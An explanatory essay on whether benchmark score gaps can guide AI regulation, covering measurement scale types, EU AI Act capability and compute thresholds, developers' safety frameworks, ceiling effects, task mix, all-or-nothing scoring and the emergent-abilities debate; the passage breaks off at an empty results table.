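# Should benchmark score gaps guide AI deployment and regulation when the shape of the scale is unknown?

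## What does a benchmark score gap tell us, and what does it leave open?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of tasks and a rule that turns a model's answers into a single score. If three models, A, B and C, score 30%, 50% and 70% on the same benchmark, each is 20 points ahead of the one before. The scores alone do not show whether the step from B to C added as much capability, meaning what a model can do in the world, as the step from A to B. Developers and regulators nevertheless use scores to judge how dangerous a new model is, how far it exceeds an older one, and whether progress is speeding up.

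A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks solved. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, has 300 problems in its original three tiers. On those problems, the invented models' scores of 30%, 50% and 70% would mean 90, 150 and 210 solved, so each model solves 60 more than the one below it. Every problem counts the same, however hard a model finds it, and the benchmark's designers chose the problems.

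In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 February, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) used FrontierMath to explain the difficulty of interpreting score gaps to an AI audience. She calls the typical benchmark a "grab-bag" of tasks. She accepts that such scores can loosely rank models and show when one has reached a milestone, but objects to reading speed-ups, slowdowns or major jumps off a chart of scores over time. She finds it unclear what the difference between a 30% model and a 50% model should look like. The argument is much older than AI benchmarks, the post has no new data, and Vaintrob warned readers that she had no real background in benchmarking or statistics.

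### Stevens's scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. They disagreed about, among other things, a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before. For length, Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate.

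Stevens's lowest kind, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The other three matter for benchmarks.

| Scale | What the numbers give | Changes that do no damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | The order of things, without the distances between them | Any monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the order but may stretch or shrink the gaps | Hardness of minerals |
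| Interval | Order, and differences that one can compare | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios, counted from a true zero | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, or a count of eggs |

An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, lets us compare the sizes of gaps but not the ratios of readings. Water at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius is at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The gaps are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 in Fahrenheit, so the second gap is twice the first on both scales. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50. According to Stevens, degrees are equal because thermometer makers mark them off by equal volumes of expansion. Nobody has shown that solving 60 more benchmark problems always marks the same increase in capability.

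Stevens also offers a quick check. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values, it is not an interval scale. Squaring the three invented scores gives 900, 2,500 and 4,900. The models stay in the same order, but the second step is one and a half times the first. Taking square roots gives about 5.5, 7.1 and 8.4, and the second step is about four-fifths of the first. Someone who knows only that higher scores go with greater capability has no reason to prefer any of these three sets of numbers.

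A benchmark score is a count of tasks solved divided by a fixed total. It has a true zero, and Stevens puts counting first among the ratio scales. The score is therefore a ratio scale for tasks solved, so we can say that model B solved five-thirds as many problems as model A. This does not make the score a ratio scale for capability, for which it may be only ordinal.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question being asked and is not a fixed property of the data. In their example, the hosts of a statisticians' reception gave guests raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared that number with the one on her own ticket, using it as a label. She then doubted that 126 people were in the room, which treats the same number as a count. Both uses were correct,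 and the second worked because she knew how the hosts had issued the tickets. Similarly, a benchmark percentage would support claims about the size of a capability gap if we knew how solved tasks relate to capability.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Stevens's scale types to AI. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal, so they show that one model is better than another, "but not by how much". Training time and energy use are measured on ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score inferred from a statistical model of test answers. He also distinguishes the instrument reading, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, which is the capability someone infers from it.

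Statisticians have long objected to applying these types too strictly, and their objection is relevant to benchmarks. Velleman and Wilkinson report a thought experiment by the statistician John Tukey about a badly calibrated postal balance that puts parcels in the right order but distorts the differences between their weights. Tukey advised transforming the readings back to a scale that behaves more simply. He added that when calibration errors are small next to the things measured, treating the readings only as a ranking discards much of their information. Stevens similarly conceded that averages taken on an ordinal scale are wrong only to the extent that its steps are unequal, and that psychologists had often got fruitful results from them.

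A scale of unknown shape may still be close to linear, with scores of 30%, 50% and 70% marking nearly equal steps in capability. A postal clerk can work out the correction for a balance by weighing objects of known weight, but benchmark users have no agreed set of known capabilities to measure, so they cannot tell whether the distortion is small enough to ignore.

### From a score to a harm

The distortion can enter at more than one step. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which builds on Vaintrob's essay, describes two steps, one from a measurement to the thing measured and another from that thing to what people care about. A regulator worried about danger has to take a third, from what a model can do to the harm that follows.

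The score on a benchmark of hacking puzzles most directly reflects skill at puzzles of that kind. But the score doesn't rise evenly with skill if the designers included many puzzles of similar difficulty, because a model that becomes able to solve them gains many points from a small improvement.

The next step is to infer the capability in question, which might be breaking into a defended company network, from skill at puzzles. Lewis's comparison with football shows the difficulty. Running speed has a scale with a true zero and equal units, and faster runners make better footballers, other things being equal, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to running speed. Likewise, even if the benchmark measured puzzle skill perfectly, the ability to break into real networks could fail to rise in proportion to it.

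Harm depends on many things outside the model, including who can use it, how good the defences are and what attackers could already do without it. If attackers can manage every stage of an operation except one, a small improvement that supplies the missing stage may matter more than a large improvement in the stages they had already mastered. Two examples from Lewis show how differently usefulness can vary with performance. An autopilot's usefulness may depend almost entirely on eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors in its control inputs. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could be transformative, and raising it further might add comparatively little.

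A little notation makes the claim exact. Write g for the score-to-capability mapping, the function that says how much capability each score stands for. It covers the first two links together. The two steps between the invented models are equal in capability if

g(50) − g(30) = g(70) − g(50).

The equation holds if g is a straight line and usually fails if g is a curve, though a curve could satisfy it by chance at these particular scores. Let h be the function from capability to harm, with users and defences held fixed. A regulator wants to compare h(g(50)) − h(g(30)) with h(g(70)) − h(g(50)). These differences may be unequal even if g is straight, because h may be curved. If both are curved, the curves can partly cancel, so evidence about g or h alone does not establish how harm changes with score.

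Lewis argues that a higher score is some evidence of greater ability as long as each link in the chain between them is positively correlated, even loosely. For the size of a score gap to reflect the size of a gap in ability, the links have to be close to lawlike. A pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but few people would call the first pupil 50% better. Sometimes the links are tight enough to compare sizes. We can say that someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because we don't have to infer their speed from a set of test questions.

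A single score can make even the ranking of two models look more certain than it is. Vaintrob describes two models, apparently Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, that were tested on FrontierMath. One solved roughly 40% of the problems in the original tiers and 20% in a harder fourth tier, while the other solved 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on which problems matter. Perrier raises the more general possibility that when models excel at different tasks, there is no single ordering from less to more capable.

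### Noise, faulty tasks and the wrong test

Benchmarks have other well-known troubles, and curing them would leave the shape of the mapping unknown.

Sampling error is the most familiar source of uncertainty. If the 300 problems are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a different draw would have given somewhat different scores. Treating the two models' results as independent, the gap between A and B is 20 points, plus or minus about 8, at the usual 95% level. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. NIST tested its statistical method for estimating the second kind on 22 models and three benchmarks. Such methods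 make the 20 points more trustworthy as a difference in accuracy. With 30,000 problems instead of 300, the margin would fall below one point, but an evaluator still wouldn't know whether the next 20 points represent as much capability.

Contaminated or faulty tasks are a separate problem from the unknown shape of the scale. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions during training, so the score partly reflects memory. A task is faulty when, for instance, its answer key is wrong. Either defect makes the score misleading, and the remedy is to fix or replace the tasks. NIST has launched a testing programme that keeps models from seeing its test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Even with new and correct questions, the score is still a percentage of tasks solved, and it is still unclear what a given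 difference in that percentage means at different points on the scale.

A benchmark can also fail to measure the capabilities its designers intended, which psychologists call a failure of construct validity. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method for checking AI benchmarks for this problem. The method annotates test items on 18 dimensions of what they demand from a model, which can reveal, for example, that a supposed reasoning test depends heavily on knowledge.

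This last trouble is harder to separate from the unknown shape than the other two. In the discussion under *General capability*, Lewis describes the distinction between order and size as partly a problem of external validity, meaning how well a test result carries over to performance elsewhere. A test can be valid enough to show which of two models will probably do better in practice, but not by how much. Separating the two problems is still useful in practice. An evaluator who discovers that a hacking benchmark mostly tests memory for known software flaws should change the benchmark, while one who is satisfied that it tests hacking still has to find out how much more hacking a model can do at 70% than at 50%.

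Developers and regulators have to decide whether to treat a 20-point gap as a quantity they can compare with another gap, add to a safety margin or divide by the months it took to appear. Many safety policies name a capability threshold at which new safeguards or limits apply, and a score often serves as evidence that a model is near it. A score 20 points below the one that marks the threshold is reassuring only if 20 points represents a large difference in capability at that part of the scale.

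Official guidance on testing has so far concentrated on the stages before results are interpreted. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft in early 2026, described consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, issued a best-practice document on evaluations that excluded the interpretation of results.

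## Which release rules and laws depend on scores, gaps or trends?

Official guidance may leave open how to interpret test results, but companies still have to draw conclusions from them when deciding whether to release a model, as do officials when deciding whether a law covers it. Release rules require four kinds of conclusion, which depend on different properties of the scale.

A rule may depend on whether a model has **reached a level**. For example, a developer might add safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking. Let s be the model's score and c the cut score, which is the score used in practice as the sign that a capability threshold has been reached. The rule applies if s ≥ c. For any strictly increasing transformation f, s ≥ c exactly when f(s) ≥ f(c), so transforming the scores doesn't change which models the rule covers, as long as the cut score is transformed in the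 same way. The rule therefore needs only an ordinal scale, although someone still has to justify the choice of c.

Another rule may depend on how a model **ranks against a reference model**, an earlier model whose risk someone has already assessed. The same reasoning applies, with the reference model's score in place of c.

A rule about the **size of a gap** requires more of the scale. If a new model may exceed the reference by at most five points, a five-point gap must mean about the same at 30% as at 80%. The score must therefore be on an interval scale or in a unit that matters in its own right, such as money or hours.

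A rule about the **rate of progress** divides gaps by time and compares the results. If the invented models A, B and C came out six months apart, progress would look steady in percentage points, but it would appear to speed up if the scores were squared and slow down if they were replaced by their square roots.

### The EU's test of high-impact capabilities

The European Union places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", including continuous risk assessment and adequate cybersecurity. A model falls into this category mainly if it has high-impact capabilities, which the EU AI Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This test depends on rank, so a model that equals the leaders qualifies, and the size of any lead over them makes no difference.

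The definition doesn't specify where the group of most advanced models ends. The group could be the top three, which can be identified by rank alone, or every model close to the leader, which requires judging the gaps between models. If the leading scores are 90%, 88% and 70%, the third model is in the top three, but whether it is close to the leader depends on what a 20-point gap represents at that end of the scale.

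The EU AI Act's *Article 51* provides two routes to classification. Under the first, evaluators use suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under the second, the European Commission designates a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark evaluations of capability. Neither route specifies a particular benchmark or score. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, such tools "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

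### Training compute in place of a score

Article 51 does set one numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Training compute, like a count of solved tasks, is on a ratio scale, but how it relates to capability is still an open question.

Compute has a practical advantage over scores because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published that July, providers should estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the compute threshold. In the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a list running to July 2026 includes no later guidelines on the subject.

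A fixed compute threshold cannot track a model's rank, because that rank changes over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that the relation between compute and capability also changes as algorithms become more efficient. It therefore proposes using compute to set a floor for classification and other evidence to set the ceiling. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned in 2025 that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider thresholds that account for capability.

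A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption, but it must show that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance has risen with compute. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from classification. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

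Most of this procedure needs only a ranking. The Commission expects the required capability to change as models improve, so a provider has to show that its model is less capable than the leading models at the time. A forecast also requires an assumption about how scores rise with compute, which later scores can test.

The guidelines also use a gap, since the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold when deciding whether the model is among the most advanced. A provider at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would presumably find it harder to argue that its model is not among them than a provider at 1.1 × 10^25. This is reasonable if extra compute simply makes a model more likely to be near the top. A fixed conversion from surplus compute to surplus capability would be harder to defend, and the guidelines do not include one.

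The Commission also suggests using compute as a proxy for the size of a capability gap when one company modifies another's model. The modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training, so the threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. The test is easy to apply, but it could exclude a modification that adds a dangerous skill with little compute, or include one that uses a lot of compute and adds very little.

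### A proposed benchmark cutoff

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how regulators could replace compute with benchmark scores. It combines several benchmarks into one number and compares that with the number for a reference model. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

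They start from a table of models' benchmark scores and standardise each benchmark by subtracting its mean and dividing by a scale factor. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models, and interpret that sum as general capability. An example with more than 30 models uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics set) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A model's total is the weighted sum of its four scores, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

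The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, so its total of 0.99 becomes the cut score. The authority that enforces the Act would choose the reference model.

The legal question is ordinal, but the formula lets points on one benchmark offset points on another. Suppose a model equals GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and MATH level 5 and beats it by 10 points on GPQA-diamond. Its total is just above the cut score if it trails GPT-4o by 16 points on HumanEval, and just below if it trails by 17. The spread of scores among the models in the table determines how many points on one benchmark offset a point on another, and nobody has shown that this ratio matches how much of one capability offsets another. We can place a model without assuming that match only when it is ahead on all four benchmarks or behind on all four.

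Hobbhahn and colleagues defend the method partly by citing evidence that models rank similarly across benchmarks. This evidence supports using benchmarks to rank models, but it does not show that their percentages can be added. They also removed benchmarks and models from the data and found the results robust enough for practical purposes, but these checks did not change the shape of each scale. The problem is likely to be small when most benchmarks rank models in the same order, but it matters for models near the cutoff with uneven results.

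To save testing costs, the study suggests screening out weaker models before computing the total. In its example, a model would be dropped if it scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or later below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. These cutoffs use only the order of scores, not the size of the gaps between them. However, the screen can give a different result from the formula. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and full marks on the other three benchmarks would fail at the first step, although its total would be 3.96. Such a model is unlikely, but this case shows that the two procedures define an advanced model differently.

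The study recommends updating the benchmarks, cutoffs and testing instructions every six months. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, so a capability score would not have to indicate harm by itself.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Companies can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the reference model either to have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or to have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards.

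If the new model qualifies, the company need not publish a summary of its safety report. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company may also skip independent external evaluation, and comparable benchmark performance is one of the conditions for qualifying.

A new model that scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark passes an ordinal comparison. A model that scores slightly higher may also qualify under the word "similarly", for either of two reasons. Suppose the reference scores 50% on a 300-task hacking benchmark and the new model scores 53%. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the evaluator cannot tell which model is better on tasks of this kind. This argument is about sampling and doesn't require an interval scale. If the benchmark were large enough to confirm the 3-point difference, the company would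 have to argue that the increase is too small to matter, which requires knowing what 3 points represents in capability or harm.

The comparison also provides only as much assurance as the reference model does. A model released before July 2025 meets the condition on its history by being on the market. A later model can serve as a reference only after a full risk assessment, which limits how far a company could go through a series of small increases.

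Under the chapter, companies also divide each systemic risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

A company that bases such a forecast on benchmark scores has to choose a scale on which to extend the trend. Suppose models A, B and C came out six months apart and the next tier starts at a score of 90%. If the gain from B to C continues at the same rate in percentage points, scores will reach 90% in six months. Extending the trend in squared scores gives eight months, and using square roots gives about five. Later scores will show which forecast was most accurate, but not whether the tier should start at 90%.

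### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

AI developers have published safety frameworks that state which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for cyberattacks, nearly all of which are stated in words rather than numbers.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if, for instance, it automates whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026, described a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. These thresholds depend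 on a model's level of capability, but they don't specify a benchmark score. A company that uses a benchmark to decide whether a model has reached one must separately judge what score is high enough.

Several frameworks refer to uplift, the gap between how well or how fast people do a task with a model and without it. Microsoft's threshold requires "meaningful" uplift for attackers with limited skills, Amazon's requires "material" uplift beyond other publicly available tools, and Google DeepMind's requires "sufficient" uplift to add expected harm at severe scale. An evaluator could measure uplift in hours, money or successful attacks. A 20-point benchmark lead over an earlier model does not show whether the uplift is meaningful.

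Some companies use such units in their thresholds. One threshold set by Magic, a developer of coding models, is at least a tenfold drop in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI ties its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to benchmarks, and Jackson and colleagues report that it planned to do the same for cyber risks.

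Thresholds for automating AI research can depend on a rate of progress. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, one sign of the Critical level for AI self-improvement is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months. Time is on a ratio scale, so "a fifth" has a clear meaning, but "equivalent progress" is harder to establish. OpenAI has to judge whether a later step between two models is as large as the earlier one, and a benchmark can show this only if equal score gaps on it represent equal gains in capability. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026, when it used the trend in a capability index to judge its own threshold for AI research and development.

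Google DeepMind's framework also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. An alert threshold has to be low enough to allow for the progress a developer might make before the next round of tests. If the critical level corresponds to a score of 60% and the alert to 50%, the 10-point margin is adequate only if scores rise by less than 10 points between rounds. Past score gains can help set the margin, but 10 points may give much less warning on another benchmark, or in a different score range on the same one.

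| Rule | Evidence used | Inference needed | Interval scale for capability required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of high-impact capabilities | Benchmarks and other indicators | Ranking against the most advanced models | No, unless "most advanced" means close to the leader |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Training compute | Reaching a level | No |
| Contesting the EU presumption | Actual or forecast scores, and surplus compute | Ranking, with some weight on a gap in compute | Only if surplus compute stands for a definite surplus of capability |
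| EU criterion for modified models | Compute used for the modification | Size of a gap | Compute replaces the measurement |
| Cutoff proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues | Weighted sum of benchmark scores | Ranking against a reference model | Yes, unless the model is ahead or behind on every benchmark |
| Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | Benchmark performance, among other things | Ranking, and the size of any increase allowed | Only to justify a real increase as small |
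| Code of Practice, date of the next risk tier | Forecasts | Rate of progress towards a level | No, but the date depends on the curve chosen |
| OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels | Capability tests and expert judgement | Reaching a level | No |
| Uplift thresholds at Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind | People's results with and without the model | Size of a gap | Yes, though hours or money may serve |
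| OpenAI's self-improvement threshold | Time taken by a generational improvement | Rate of progress | Yes, to call two improvements equivalent |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Scores on early-warning tests | Reaching a level, with a gap in reserve | Only if a fixed number of points must always give the same warning |

### How clearly the frameworks define their thresholds

A threshold stated in words avoids false precision, but it can be so vague that outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall grades ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every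 criterion would have scored 54%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. Several also measured risk relative to competitors. This comparison requires only rankings, but Stelling and colleagues warn that it could let standards weaken across the industry, since each company can justify its own risk by pointing to the others.

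They would prefer companies to state a tolerable risk as a probability and severity of harm, then match each measurable sign of risk to the safeguards it requires. They also want a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. If the sign of risk is a benchmark score, the margin will be a number of points, so the shape of the scale would matter more if the thresholds were more precise.

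The grades cover what companies had written down by late 2025, not how they behaved, and they involve the graders' judgement. They are also weighted scores, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean its framework controls twice as much risk as one with 17%.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models used internally, but it doesn't set a benchmark score. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be easier for a regulator to prove that a company ignored a stated cut score than that it misjudged whether a risk was "severe", so the law could discourage companies from stating one.

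## Why can equal score gains hide unequal capability gains?

Several common benchmark features can make equal score gains reflect unequal capability gains, which is a problem for rules that depend on score gaps or rates of improvement. Some make the relationship between score and capability nonlinear but leave models in the right order, some can also change the order, and some only add random error.

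### Floors and ceilings

No model can score below 0% or above 100%. A model may improve a great deal before it solves its first task on a very hard test, and it may keep improving after it has solved every task on an easy one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Astra's perfect score doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before it failed. On a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The gap grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, with Sol now near the bottom of the scale. Memory may explain part of the change, because the models may have seen the older flaws in training, a possibility that led OpenAI to build the new version.

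Near a benchmark's maximum score, large differences in capability can produce small differences in score, and two models that both reach 100% tie however much they differ. Just below the maximum, a few odd tasks can decide which model is ahead. On ARC-AGI-1, an early set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 97.5%, although the successor leads by 11 points on a harder test of work in a computer terminal. A company that compared a new model with a reference model on ARC-AGI-1 would find them "similar" almost regardless of what the new model could do.

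Stretching the ends of the scale is a partial remedy. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and tried to predict missing scores from known ones. They compared seven transformations, and their best method used the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. On that scale, the step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 units and the step from 89% to 99% is 2.50. The logit helps predict other scores, but this doesn't show that the second step is six times as large in capability.

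### The mix of difficulties

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks at ten levels of difficulty, and a model solves every task up to its own level. With ten tasks at each level, each step up adds 10 points. If the designers instead include five tasks at each of levels 1 to 4, 60 at level 5, and four at each of levels 6 to 10, a model that moves from level 4 to level 5 goes from 20% to 80%, but moving to level 6 raises its score only to 84%. Even if the levels mark equal steps in capability, the first step adds 60 points and the second adds 4.

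If θ is a model's ability and F(θ) is the share of tasks no harder than θ, the score is s = F(θ). The score then rises with ability at a rate equal to the density of tasks at difficulty θ. Equal score gains mean equal ability gains only where the designers have spread the tasks evenly across difficulty. To know whether they have, they would need a scale of difficulty, which some statistical models try to estimate.

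Lizka Vaintrob points out that a 20-point jump on FrontierMath's 300 problems has at least two explanations. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the model may have learned one skill that let it solve about 60 similar problems. An evaluator can tell these apart only by looking at which problems the model solved.

Vaintrob also suspects that the clustering is systematic. When existing benchmarks cannot separate the models on the market, designers have a reason to build new ones that can, using tasks near the ability of current models. She has the impression that different benchmarks rarely show jumps and plateaus at the same time. We would expect this if the task mix caused many of them, but she has not checked the pattern systematically.

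Models differ in which tasks they find hard, so a benchmark's mix of tasks can change their ranking as well as the size of the gaps between them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of long jobs on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim. On tasks that need visual precision, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9. On tasks where the agent has to know when to ask the user a question, Opus led by 52.0 to 43.1. The benchmark has 45 visual tasks and only six that involve asking the user, so the second comparison is shaky. But reversing those task counts would probably help Opus in the overall ranking.

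### All-or-nothing scoring

On many long tasks, a model earns credit only if it gets every step right. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is p^50.

| Success per step | Average number of steps to the first error | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 8% |
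| 98% | 50 | 36% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 95% |

The gain from 8% to 36% looks slightly larger than the gain from 36% to 61%. Measured by success per step, it is three times as large (three points against one), but measured by the average number of steps to the first error, it is only three-fifths as large (30 against 50). All three columns rank the models in the same order, so this kind of scoring changes the relative sizes of the gaps but not the ranking. None of the columns is obviously the true measure of capability.

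The formula is a simplification, because a model can notice and repair its mistakes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents spent under 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, and their results fell steeply with task length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while no model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. We would expect this pattern if errors compound, though long tasks may also contain harder steps.

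### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic is central to an older dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear like this, a model's low score is only weak evidence that the next model will lack them.

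In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities usually look sudden because of the researcher's metric. A model may steadily improve at choosing each token (a word or piece of a word). But if an answer of L tokens counts only when every token is right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right, and it seems to shoot up. This formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledged is not really true.

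They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by asking the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump with model size. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. They also generated more test questions, which showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were doing better than chance.

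For other model families, they used published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models using the probability given to each answer, the jumps they examined disappeared. They also chose a sharp metric to produce apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps.

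This is strong evidence that a metric can create a jump, but weaker evidence that the smooth curve is the right one, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with four of its five digits right.

Later researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. They found a threshold in the loss at which abilities appear, even on continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Lu and colleagues argued instead that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. Some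 of the disagreement is also about what "emergent" means. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some studies call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, and changing the metric does not affect that claim.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of jumps in capability as contested, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers still cannot say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. An evaluator who sees a jump on an all-or-nothing test can rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric. If the jump disappears, the all-or-nothing score alone is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model, although what users can get done may still change suddenly.

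### Partial and full credit

OSWorld 2.0 reports both binary and partial accuracy for its 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. An evaluator checks each task at about 27 points on average. As *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains, binary accuracy counts a task only if its final score is 1, while partial accuracy averages the fine-grained scores over all the tasks. A model that earns half the credit on every task gets 50% partial accuracy and 0% binary accuracy, while a model that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest gets 50% on both.

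The table gives results from *OSWorld 2.0* and, for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
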